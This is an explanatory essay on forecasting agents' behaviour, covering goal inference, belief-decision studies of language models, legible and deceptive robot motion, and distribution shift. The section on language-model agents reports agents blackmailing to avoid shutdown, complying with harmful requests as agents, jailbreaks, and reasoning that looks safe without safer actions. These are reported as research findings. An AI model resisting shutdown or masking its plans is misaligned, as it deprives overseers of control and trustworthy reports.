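Q is the value of the action to an agent with that goal. For a robot travelling to an address, Q is roughly the negative of the trip's length if it goes that way. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the agent chooses the best action. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it becomes almost certain to choose the best action.

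Suppose a robot has a 70% chance of being on its way to a bakery and a 30% chance of being on its way to the school. At a junction where it can go left or right, it turns left, which is two blocks shorter than turning right if it is going to the school and two blocks longer if it is going to the bakery. How much the observer should learn from this depends on β:

| β (per block) | Chance of turning left if going to the school | Chance of turning left if going to the bakery | Chance that it is going to the school |
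|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 38% | 41% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 76% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.4% |

The observer can then predict what the robot will do in new surroundings by averaging over the possible goals:

P(new action) = sum over goals of P(new action | goal, new surroundings) × P(goal | past actions)

Suppose β is 1, and roadworks block the usual street at the next junction. Turning right now makes the route to the school two blocks shorter and the route to the bakery two blocks longer. The chance that the robot turns right is 0.76 × 0.88 + 0.24 × 0.12, or about 70%.

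The observer can make this calculation without ever having seen the robot meet roadworks, but she needs a map and must have thought of the right goal. If the robot is going to a charging station, the formula will still divide 100% of the probability between the school and the bakery. Baker and colleagues contrast this method with ones that learn directly from examples which action an agent takes in each situation. Those methods need a lot of data and don't generalize when the environment changes unexpectedly.

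A single action often isn't enough to identify a goal. In some cases in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model had to infer from an agent's moves which arrangement of blocks the agent was trying to build. In one case, the model had only one move to go on and judged that it fitted all the candidate goals equally well. In another, it had three moves, which put block A on block S and block C on A, and it correctly picked the goal that contained this stack.

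### Whether people infer goals this way

Baker and colleagues tested the formula against human judgements by showing 16 people animations of a mouse running to a piece of cheese. In one condition the mouse always took a fairly direct path, and in the other it always ran first to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box, although nothing forced it to. The participants then predicted its path from a new starting point. After seeing one run, both groups expected a direct path. With each further run, people in the second condition became more confident that the mouse would pass through the unmarked spot.

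This is what Bayes' rule predicts if people start with a strong prior for simple goals. One indirect path could be an accident, but four indirect paths through the same place are much more likely if that place is part of the goal. The inference also depends on whether the surroundings explain the detour. Given the same curved paths with an obstacle in the way, the model inferred a simple goal and predicted a straight path once the obstacle was gone.

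*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reports three experiments in which participants watched "aliens" move through simple mazes. In the first, 16 people rated how likely it was that the alien was heading for each of three marked goals while it was still on its way. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four complete trips and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point.

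The researchers compared these judgements with four versions of the model, which differ in what they assume about goals. The table gives the correlation between each version and the participants' answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| Assumption about goals | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change after any step | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
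| A fixed goal, possibly with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the alien last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule in the last row did nearly as well as the best version at judging the current goal, because most paths pointed clearly at one goal. It failed when the last few steps were ambiguous but the earlier path was not. For example, some mazes had a wall with a gap that gave a short cut to goal B. If the alien walked round the wall instead, participants rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B because the alien had not taken the short cut, even though its latest steps suited both goals equally.

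Explaining past behaviour turned out to be quite different from predicting future behaviour. The version with changing goals matched people best in the first two experiments but did much worse in the third. It modelled every stop as an arbitrary change of goal, so it predicted more of them. The version with one fixed goal had the opposite problem, predicting the most direct route however many times the alien had taken a detour.

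These experiments also show that β depends on the observer's list of goals as well as on the agent. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal version fitted best with β at 0.5, and the version with changing goals with β at 2. Every detour counted as a mistake in the fixed-goal version, so the same aliens looked less rational. An observer who finds an agent erratic may therefore have overlooked one of its goals.

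However, the correlation of 0.97 measures agreement with people's judgements, not the accuracy of those judgements. The aliens were animations that followed paths chosen by the researchers, and the participants knew they were watching intelligent creatures with goals. The experiments are good evidence that people infer goals in roughly this way, but we need other evidence to know whether this method works on real agents.

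### Whether agents keep to a goal

Even a small chance that an agent will change its goal matters over a long period. If a robot has a 1% chance of changing its destination at each junction, the chance that it has kept its original destination is 82% after 20 junctions but only 37% after 100. An observer who expects such changes should also give less weight to older actions, as the model with changing goals does.

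Describing a goal more generally can make it more stable. A delivery robot's destination changes with every parcel, so yesterday's trips are poor evidence of where it will go today. But its tendency to go to whatever address its operator gives it may last for years. An observer who attributes this general goal to the robot can use all the old trips as evidence, as long as she can find out the new address.

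Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested how well a known goal describes a real agent's behaviour. They told GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in a grid with walls. The model received the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time.

The researchers rotated and reflected the grids, swapped their rows and columns, and exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how well the model moved. Forecasting from goals depends on this kind of consistency, where the correct moves change but the model still finds them about as often. The model's moves became less optimal in larger grids and in grids with more walls, so the forecast still depended on the task's difficulty.

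The model also tended to move towards objects that were irrelevant to its goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the model no longer needed the key but still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that were not optimal, 75% were towards the key. In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and one of them passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, but an observer who knew only the goal would have had no reason to expect one route over the other.

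In the grid with the useless key and no door, the model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time. So an observer who predicted the outcome from the goal would nearly always have been right, though sometimes wrong about the route.

### Whether agents act on their beliefs

The tests of risk knowledge showed that agents often fail to avoid a danger they can describe. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in much simpler decisions. They again used GPT-OSS-20B, in a nine-by-nine grid with a key and a door, and recorded 3,194 decisions to go left, right, up or down.

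The researchers used some of these decisions to estimate how much the model "valued" each position. They then predicted its other moves by assuming that it would usually go to the neighbouring square with the highest estimated value. These predictions were right 45.2% of the time, but only 29.2% of the time when the model had to choose before reasoning, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

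This is a poor result, especially since the researchers used the model's internal activations, which an outside observer wouldn't have. Part of the problem may be their method, which compares only the squares one step away. But the same method recovered much more of the structure in a perfect planner's choices, so the model's behaviour is probably part of the problem too. In the grids with a working door, Arghal and colleagues found that 98.7% of the model's moves were optimal. An observer told the goal would probably have predicted its moves much better than one who tried to infer its values from its choices.

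Okcu and colleagues also give three examples in which the model walked into a wall, although it correctly reported, when asked, that the way was blocked. To measure such failures more generally, they estimated from its activations where the model "believed" it was, and calculated how much value it lost by not choosing the best move given that belief. Reasoning reduced the average loss by 43% without making the estimated beliefs more precise, so the improvement seems to have come from the model acting more consistently on them. This suggests that an agent's beliefs predict its behaviour better when it reasons before acting than when it answers immediately.

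### Predicting many answers from one belief

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether an observer can infer a language model's beliefs and use them to predict what it will do. If a model acts as if it has a belief, a single number for how strongly it believes a claim should predict its answers to many different questions about that claim.

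Nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, judged 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, they read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, they read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

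For each case, the researchers asked for 16 responses in separate prompts. Three were judgements of probability: a number, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice between five ranges. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One simply asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented four decisions in three ways each. For example, these instructions all imply that the model should say yes if it thinks the chance of disease is at least 20%:

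- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Decide whether to accept a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is four times as costly as screening a healthy patient.

The researchers assumed that the model has a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, and that its chance of saying yes to decision j is given by

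logit P(yes to j) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns a probability into a number that can take any value. They estimated αⱼ and βⱼ for each decision from past cases, and required βⱼ to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Together, αⱼ and βⱼ determine how strong the belief must be before the model is more likely to say yes than no. βⱼ also has much the same role as the rationality parameter in goal inference, because a high value means that the answer switches sharply from no to yes around that threshold.

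Suppose a model has a threshold of 20% and a βⱼ of 3. It will say yes 83% of the time if its degree of belief is 30%, and 8% of the time if it is 10%. An observer who learns the degree of belief from one question can therefore predict the answer to another.

Smolin and Wilder tested this on cases they hadn't used to fit the formula. They inferred z from the three probability judgements and predicted the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. They measured accuracy with the concordance index, which extends AUC to answers with more than two possible values. For highly capable models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses (R²). The predictions were much worse for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more complicated curves made almost no difference to accuracy.

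In these tests, the observer had already seen how the model answered the same kinds of question in other cases. The researchers made the task harder by using one formula for every decision:

logit P(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold implied by the instruction, 20% in all three examples above. They could then fit α and β on two ways of presenting a decision and predict answers to the third, or do the same with domains. They also tried changing the presentation and the domain together. For the most capable models, the AUC stayed close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Weaker models were significantly harder to predict than when the observer had examples of the same kind of question.

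Weaker models also responded differently to equivalent instructions. They often needed a stronger belief to say yes when the decision was described as a bet, while the strongest model largely did not. An observer could still predict some of the weaker models' answers, because these depended on the strength of the same belief, but would need to learn a separate threshold for each wording.

This is good evidence that forecasts from beliefs can stay accurate under some changes of conditions. The relationship between beliefs and decisions transferred, but the observer still had to infer the belief for each new patient or game from the model's other answers about it. For the best models, a single question asking for a numerical probability gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other answers.

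A belief may also change while a model is reasoning. In one experiment, two models reasoned about the same case five times, then gave a probability five times from each version of the reasoning. Across 30 cases per domain, about half the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the versions. An observer who wants to predict a particular run of an agent should therefore query that run, because another copy of the same model may have reached a different conclusion.

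The experiment covers only a narrow kind of behaviour. Every unknown had two possible answers, and every decision was a single response to a prompt. Most prompts told the model which threshold or payoffs to use, so the observer didn't have to guess the model's goal. An agent that spends a day repairing software has beliefs about hundreds of files, changes them after every test, and decides for itself which problem to work on next. Smolin and Wilder leave it to future research whether beliefs predict behaviour in tasks beyond single decisions.

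### When several explanations fit

Baker and colleagues assumed that the agent knew its surroundings and inferred its goals, while Smolin and Wilder mostly supplied the goals and inferred the beliefs. Inferring both at once is harder because different pairs of goals and beliefs can explain the same actions. If a robot turns round at a bridge, it may be going to the school and believe the bridge is closed, or it may be going to a charging station on this side of the river and have no belief about the bridge.

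Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make a more general version of this objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a set of preferences plus a "planner" that turns those preferences into actions. Any preferences can explain any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. For example, a chess player who keeps winning might want to win and be good at chess. She might also want to lose and be so bad at losing that she always picks the move that works best against her aim. Or she might want nothing and just happen to make those moves. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't reject the strange explanations for being complicated, because they are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler.

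This problem is serious for building a machine that gives people what they want, which was the paper's main subject, but less so for predicting behaviour. The player who wants to win and the player who wants to lose but always does the opposite of what that goal requires will make the same moves in every position, including ones nobody has seen before. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict every action perfectly, and show that the agent's preferences would still be unknown.

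An observer can sometimes predict what an agent will do without knowing which explanation of its behaviour is right, because the action is likely under each of them. Suppose an observer at a bridge thinks there is a 60% chance that a robot is going to the school and a 40% chance that it is going to the charging station. If a robot with either goal would turn left at the next junction 90% of the time, she can be 90% confident that it will turn left. But suppose someone tells the robot that the bridge is open. If it would then cross 90% of the time on its way to the school and 10% of the time on its way to the charging station, she can be only 58% confident that it will cross.

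This reply has an important gap because, while Mill Lane is open, a robot that "wants nothing" and repeats a fixed sequence of turns looks exactly like one that wants to reach the school. The two explanations give different predictions only when the lane closes, which is when the observer most needs the forecast. Another 200 ordinary trips wouldn't help the observer choose between them, because both explanations predict those trips equally well.

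Seeing a trip under different conditions would make it much easier for the observer to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose she thinks they are equally likely. She expects a robot trying to reach the school to find its way round a closed road 90% of the time, and one repeating a fixed sequence to do so 10% of the time. After seeing one successful detour, she should be 90% confident that the robot is trying to reach the school. Arghal and colleagues note that an observer who can design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal through experiments, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

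## Signals that reveal what an agent will do next

In the broad sense, a signal is anything observable that helps predict an agent's next action. If a robot slows down and turns its wheels before a junction, for example, an observer can often tell which way it will go without testing it or knowing its goal or history. Biologists who study animal communication use "signal" more narrowly, and their distinction helps explain which observations are reliable.

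Biologists distinguish cues, which give information by accident, from signals, which exist because of their effect on an observer. The carbon dioxide that mosquitoes use to find mammals is a cue, because mammals don't breathe it out to attract mosquitoes. A wasp's yellow and black stripes are a signal, because they evolved to warn birds. Similarly, a robot's turning wheels are a cue and its flashing indicator is a signal.

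A cue stays reliable as long as the same process produces both the cue and the action. For example, a robot with ordinary wheels has to point them where it is going, so the wheels show its direction. If an engineer replaces them with wheels that can roll in any direction, the cue disappears, even though nobody meant to hide anything.

A sender may benefit from a false signal, so observers need a reason to trust one. Some signals are reliable because they are hard to fake. For example, a red deer stag needs a large body to produce a very deep roar. Others are reliable because the sender and the observer want the same thing, as when a delivery robot's owner and a pedestrian both want to avoid a collision. Such a signal can still be wrong if the robot's indicator is broken.

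Deceptive signals can survive if they are rare enough or if ignoring an honest one is very harmful. Hoverflies cannot sting but have stripes like a wasp's. If a sting harms a bird four times as much as a meal benefits it, the bird should avoid striped insects whenever more than one in five of them can sting.

### Movement that shows where a robot is going

Legibility is how quickly an agent's movement reveals its goal to an observer who doesn't know the goal. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) contrast legibility with "predictability", meaning how well a movement matches the expectations of an observer who already knows the goal. Their sense of the word is much narrower than predictability in general, so "expected motion" is a clearer name.

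Moving as an observer expects can conflict with revealing the goal early. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for one of two cups that stand close together. An observer who knows which cup is the target expects the arm to move in a straight line. But the straight paths to the two cups are nearly the same for much of the way. If the arm first swings out to the target's side, its path is less expected but reveals the goal sooner.

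Dragan and Srinivasa calculate what the observer should infer with Bayes' rule for goals. They assume that a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises, and approximate all the ways of completing the movement by the cheapest one. This gives

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ exp(−[C(S→Q) + V(Q→G) − V(S→G)]) × P(G)

S is the starting point, Q is where the arm is now, and G is a possible goal. C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, and V is the lowest possible cost between two points. The expression in square brackets is the extra cost of going to G by this path instead of the best one. The higher this extra cost is for a goal, the less likely that goal is.

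For example, suppose the arm starts at (0, 0), the cups are at (−1, 4) and (1, 4), each unit of length costs 1, and the observer thinks both cups are equally likely. The arm is going to the right cup. Halfway along the straight path, it is at (0.5, 2), which is 2.06 from the right cup and 2.50 from the left one. Everything else in the formula is the same for both cups, so

P(right cup) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.06 − 2.50)) ≈ 0.61

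If the arm goes through (1.5, 2) instead, it is still 2.06 from the right cup but 3.20 from the left one, and the probability rises to about 0.76.

The legibility score measures the whole movement by averaging the probability of the true goal G* over time:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is usually T − t, where T is the total duration, so early information counts for more. If the arm moves at a constant speed, the two paths compare as follows:

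| | Straight path | Wide approach |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4.12 | 4.56 |
| Probability of the right cup when the arm is level with y = 2 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Legibility score | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The wide approach is about 11% longer than the straight path, and an observer who knows the goal would consider it about 0.65 times as likely.

These probabilities depend on how efficient the observer expects the arm to be. If the penalty for each unit of length were 2 instead of 1, they would be 0.71 and 0.91 at the same two points. The penalty has the same role as the rationality parameter in goal inference, since a detour is more informative if the agent rarely makes one by mistake.

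Exaggerating a movement doesn't always make its goal clearer. With three cups in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because swinging to either side would suggest another cup.

### Whether people read the movement correctly

Dragan and Srinivasa tested these ideas on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reaching for one of two objects. One group, who knew the goal, drew the movement they expected, watched the video, and rated how well it matched on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the direct movement 0.8 points higher than the exaggerated one.

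The other group didn't know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. A wrong answer scored 0, and a correct answer scored more the earlier it came. The average score was 6.75 for the exaggerated movement and 5.73 for the direct one, while guessing at random times would have scored 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but each explained only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

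The expected contrast did not appear for HERB, whose exaggerated movement matched people's expectations at least as well as its direct one. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, all five described different movements. One thought its hand was so large that it would knock over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support. The formula can only describe what these observers expect if it measures efficiency as they do, and people seem to have very different ideas about what is efficient for an unfamiliar body.

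Exaggeration is useful only up to a point. In the formula, the observer can only choose between the two cups, so swinging further to the right can keep making the right cup more likely. But a real observer can conclude that the robot is broken or going somewhere else. The formula omits these possibilities, which is the same problem as overlooking the charging station when inferring a delivery robot's destination.

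In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa tested how large a detour helps observers identify where a moving dot is going. They made seven videos of the dot moving to one of two goals. The first showed the direct path, and the others allowed progressively larger detours, with limits from 10 to 320 on a measure based on squared speed. In 297 usable responses, people identified the goal best when the limit was 40, and they did not do significantly worse at higher limits.

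However, with the largest detour people tended to answer either at once or near the end, so this measure provided little information about the middle of the movement. The researchers therefore showed 90 people only the first half of the movement. Those who saw the moderate detour were right more often and more confident than those who saw either the direct path or the largest detour. People also believed more strongly that a robot making a very large detour was heading for neither goal.

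Legible movement also seems to help people who work with a robot. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues found in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* that it led to more fluent collaboration than expected movement did. They also found that movement planned only to reach the goal and avoid collisions could harm coordination.

People's reactions also depend on how the robot has performed before. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised a robot arm as it put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes. They could push the arm towards the right hole if they thought it was making a mistake. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded on 75% of trials for half the participants and on 25% for the others. It moved directly, legibly, or in a way that hid its goal.

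People failed to make necessary corrections more often with the incompetent robot, and made unnecessary ones more often with the competent robot. The researchers had expected the reverse, with people trusting the competent robot too much and interfering needlessly with the incompetent one. People may have given up on a robot that failed most of the time, so a missing correction doesn't necessarily show that they failed to predict the mistake. An experiment that measures only when people intervene can't easily separate what they predicted from what they thought was worth doing.

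Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, point out that a robot with a clear goal can still violate people's expectations if it changes plan abruptly, jitters or recovers strangely from an error. One unexplained lunge would barely change an average legibility score, but they suggest it may matter more than many normal trials.

### Informing some observers and misleading others

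A movement only informs observers who can see it. A robot waiter may swing towards a table to show where it is going, but a customer looking the other way will miss the signal. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, designed a planner that puts the part of the path revealing the robot's goal where a particular observer can see it.

The same mathematics can also be used to generate movements that hide a goal. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) generated movements ranging from very legible to deliberately ambiguous in simulated reaching tasks.

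*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two aims. It describes a planner that tries to reveal a robot's goal to friendly observers while hiding it from hostile ones. The planner can mislead a hostile observer by heading for a decoy goal first, or it can avoid the area that this observer can see. In one simulated test, a friendly and a hostile observer watched partly overlapping areas in front of the possible goals. The legibility scores were:

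| Path | Friendly observer | Hostile observer |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Decoy | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Avoiding the hostile observer's area | 0.54 | 0 |

The score of 0 comes from a convention that an observer who sees nothing assigns zero probability to the true goal, though such an observer could still guess from the list of goals.

This worked because the observers could see different parts of the path. In another test, the hostile observer could see everything the friendly one saw. The planner gave the friendly observer four times as much weight, but misleading the hostile observer also made the path less legible to the friendly one. The friendly observer's score fell from 0.43 to 0.39, and the hostile observer's fell from 0.44 to 0.40. Two observers who see the same movement and reason the same way will draw the same conclusion, so movement alone cannot inform one and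 deceive the other.

Yammanuru and colleagues tested the planner only on simulated observers, which applied the formula without allowing for deception. Deception can be very effective against such observers. When the possible goals lay in opposite directions, the decoy path reduced the legibility score from 0.68 to 0.23, and for part of the trip the observer was almost certain the robot was going to the wrong goal. A person who had seen the trick before might be much harder to fool.

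### Slowing cars and external displays

Drivers and pedestrians can settle who goes first with a nod or a wave. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to do this, so pedestrians have to rely on how the car moves or on an external display, such as a strip of lights or a written message that the car is giving way.

Slowing down is mostly a cue, because a car has to slow down in order to stop. Physics limits how misleading this cue can be, since a car moving at speed v must brake at a rate of at least v²/(2d) to stop within a distance d. At 50 km/h, stopping within 40 metres requires a comfortable 2.4 metres per second squared. Stopping within 20 metres requires 4.8, and stopping within 12 metres requires 8, which is close to the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road. A pedestrian who sees a car still travelling at 50 km/h less than 12 metres away can be fairly sure it won't stop in time,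 whatever its display shows.

Slowing down is a weaker signal, because a car may slow for a bend, a speed bump or another vehicle and then speed up again. Pagliarani and colleagues make a similar point about robots, whose hesitation may reflect caution, giving way, a change of plan or a fault.

Engineers can make a car's slowing more legible by exaggerating it, as with the robot arm. Suppose two cars travelling at 50 km/h begin to brake steadily 40 metres from a crossing. One will stop 2 metres before it and the other 10 metres before it. When they are 15 metres away, the first is still moving at about 29 km/h, but the second has slowed to about 20 km/h. Stopping farther from the crossing therefore gives the pedestrian clearer evidence earlier.

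A car's display is a signal with no physical connection to the brakes. Its main advantage is that it can light up before the car has slowed noticeably, but that is when a pedestrian has the least chance to check it against the car's motion.

When the display and the car's motion disagree, an observer should weigh both. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the car will stop. The display lights up on 95% of approaches where the car stops and on 1% of those where it doesn't, so seeing it light up should make her 99% confident. But the car is still at full speed 20 metres away, which happens on 5% of approaches where it stops and 90% of those where it doesn't. If the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the car stops, the chance that it will stop is now 84%.

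That still leaves almost a one-in-six chance that it won't. The true risk may be higher, because the disagreement suggests that the display has failed or the car has changed its plan. In either case, the display would be less reliable on this approach than it is on average.

The pedestrian is in a similar position to the bird, but her mistakes are much more serious. If being hit is 100,000 times as bad as waiting a few seconds, she should rely on the display alone only if it is wrong less than about once in 100,000 times. By the 3/n rule, establishing this would take about 300,000 approaches in which the display lit up and the car stopped every time. Fifty successful crossings would be far too few to show that she could ignore the car's speed, though they might make her feel safe.

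This supports the recommendation by Pagliarani and colleagues that robots should show what they will do mainly through movement. They think other cues should clarify ambiguous movement but not make up for behaviour that people can't understand. A car, for example, would brake early and use its display to confirm that it is giving way.

### What language-model agents report about themselves

Language models can answer questions about what they would do, which seems to give observers an easy way to predict their behaviour. Many AI safety tests describe a situation and ask the model to choose an action. In one example, the model is a babysitter and must choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. It isn't surprising that models can choose the safe option.

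An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that supplies the model with information, carries out its commands and often gives it a memory. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a model's questionnaire answers are unlikely to show how an agent built on that model will behave. They identify four differences between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent.

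A questionnaire gives a model different input from what an agent would receive in a real situation. In a questionnaire, the model might read that its developer will replace it tomorrow, then answer whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid this. A real agent might learn of its replacement from an email about a software upgrade, among unrelated emails about lunch plans and fire safety. It would have to notice the email and work out what it meant, and nobody would point out that copying itself was an option.

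An agent's output is also different, because it isn't limited to a few suggested answers. The agent can combine many small actions that may each look harmless, such as opening a file and sending a message. Agents interact with their surroundings over many steps, so an early result can change what they do later. The scaffold can also change how the model processes information, by making it plan, divide a task into parts or consult its memory.

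Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young support this argument with several kinds of evidence. Models often change their answers after small changes in wording that don't affect the meaning. If a model predicts different behaviour for two descriptions of the same situation, at least one prediction must be wrong. Models may also predict that they would refuse a harmful request, then comply when it comes with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around their safety training.

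In some experiments, models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. In another experiment, agents with harmless instructions sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. This happened with models from all the leading developers, in up to 96% of cases. Tests of risk knowledge also found that agents could describe some dangers that they then failed to avoid.

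But some of this evidence shows only that agents behave worse on average than the answers suggest. An observer could still use the answers to tell which agent is safer. Suppose three models comply with 1%, 2% and 4% of harmful requests in a chat, and with 20%, 30% and 50% as agents. The chat results greatly underestimate how often the agents comply, but they rank the three models correctly.

Another result is harder to reconcile with this defence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment in which researchers gave standard safety training to a model that had learned to misbehave. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. If training can improve a model's answers without improving its actions, two models with equally good answers may behave very differently as agents. Researchers would have to test many models in both ways and compare the rankings to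 find out how common this is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

There is also evidence that some self-reports predict behaviour. Smolin and Wilder found that a capable model's stated probability that a patient was ill predicted its screening decisions and bets about the same patient. The model had the same facts when it stated the probability and when it made the decision, and it did each in a single response. A self-report is probably most useful when the agent gives it in the situation where it will act, with the same information, tools and instructions.

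The reliability of an agent's report about itself depends on what the observer asks. An agent may be able to report which file it is about to edit but not whether the edit will work, because that also depends on the file. In tests of overconfidence, even agents that had already finished their tasks could badly misjudge whether they had succeeded.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning comes from the same run as the action, so an observer who can read it doesn't have to ask what the agent would do in a hypothetical situation.

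The intermediate steps an agent writes out should be most informative when the agent needs them to complete the task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe a scaffold for Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. The scaffold made a model explore and evaluate intermediate steps, which raised its success rate from about 7% to as much as 74%. The model's final answer must have depended on those steps, so an observer who read them would have learned something about the answer. A model can delete a file without writing any such steps, so an observer may have nothing useful to read beforehand.

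In the experiments on beliefs, about half the variation in the models' answers to a given case arose after the reasoning was complete, so even someone who understood the reasoning perfectly could have explained only the other half. The questions were simple, and the result doesn't show how well a person could predict what an agent will do over a long task by reading its plan.

A model's written reasoning is a cue if the model writes it only because doing so helps to solve the problem. It becomes partly a signal if developers also reward the model for reasoning that looks safe, and the model may then learn to write safer-looking text without changing its actions. Training on reasoning can also change the model's actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite deliberative alignment, which trains models to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering. This training made models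 more resistant to jailbreaks and substantially reduced covert behaviour.

An observer should usually learn more from finding a harmful plan than from not finding one. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files on 10% of runs. Its reasoning contains a plan to delete them on 60% of those runs, and on 1% of the others, where it later drops the plan. If the observer finds such a plan, the chance of a wrongful deletion rises from 10% to about 87%. If she doesn't, it falls only to about 4%. Stopping the agent whenever a plan appears would prevent most of the deletions, but four in every hundred runs would still end in one with no warning in the agent's reasoning.

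## How forecasts lose accuracy when conditions change

An observer relies on what she learned under earlier conditions, whether she predicts an agent's behaviour from its record, its goals or its signals. Even when a car's display lights up, she judges how likely the car is to stop from past encounters. When conditions change, usually only part of what she learned becomes misleading. If she can identify that part, she can keep using the rest.

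### What changes and what still holds

The mildest shifts only change how often familiar situations occur. Suppose a delivery robot is late on 2% of dry trips and 20% of wet ones, and one trip in ten is wet. It is late on 3.8% of all trips. In a month when half the trips are wet, this rises to 11%, although the robot performs as before in each kind of weather. The observer can calculate the new rate from the old record if she noted the weather and has seen enough wet trips. Such a change can be sudden, as when a blackout in San Francisco meant that driverless taxis encountered dark traffic lights across the city.

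Forecasts lose more accuracy when the same causes start to produce different effects. On dry pavement, a robot may stop half a metre after it brakes, but on ice it may slide for three metres. The observer can still predict when it will brake, because that depends on its cameras and software. But she can't use her records of dry stops to predict how far it will slide on ice, even if she reweights them.

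New instructions change what the agent tries to do but not what it can do. If the operator tells the robot to avoid the high street after 5 p.m., its evening routes will change, but its top speed and its reaction to barriers won't. An observer who predicts the robot's behaviour from its goals can add the instruction to what she knows.

After a robot's software is updated, observers can still rely on their records of the streets, the customers and anything that depends only on the robot's body, but their records of behaviour the software controls may no longer apply. For that behaviour, they can use the old version's record as a population baseline, which data from new trips should gradually outweigh.

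The agents around the robot can change too. Once pedestrians learn that it always stops for them, more of them may step in front of it. The robot responds to each pedestrian as before, but its trips take longer. A robot can also cause such a change by using forecasts. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) explains that a robot that allows for uncertainty in its forecasts moves differently from one that doesn't. The agents around it react to the difference, so their movements no longer match the data behind the forecasts. The paper proposes collecting new data while the robot drives this way, recalculating the uncertainty, and repeating until the estimate settles.

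*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists things that can change while a language model is in use: the users' prompts, the model itself, the documents it retrieves, its tools, the feedback from users, and the policy on what it should refuse. Several of these can change at once, and an observer may notice only a difference in behaviour.

### Measured losses on the road

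The best measurements of these losses come from forecasts of how road users will move, because researchers have large public collections of recorded traffic. They usually split the recordings at random, so a predictor's test contains the same kinds of scene as its training. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, instead hold out scenes that differ from the rest in a chosen way. They took about 45,000 scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo, used 70% for training and 15% to measure accuracy on familiar scenes, and kept the most unusual 15% for the final test. They did this in three ways:

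- BackgroundAgents tests whether irrelevant road users affect the forecast. Human annotators had marked which road users influenced the car's behaviour. The researchers held out the scenes with the most irrelevant ones, then deleted those road users from the scenes. Ideally, the forecast for the car shouldn't change.
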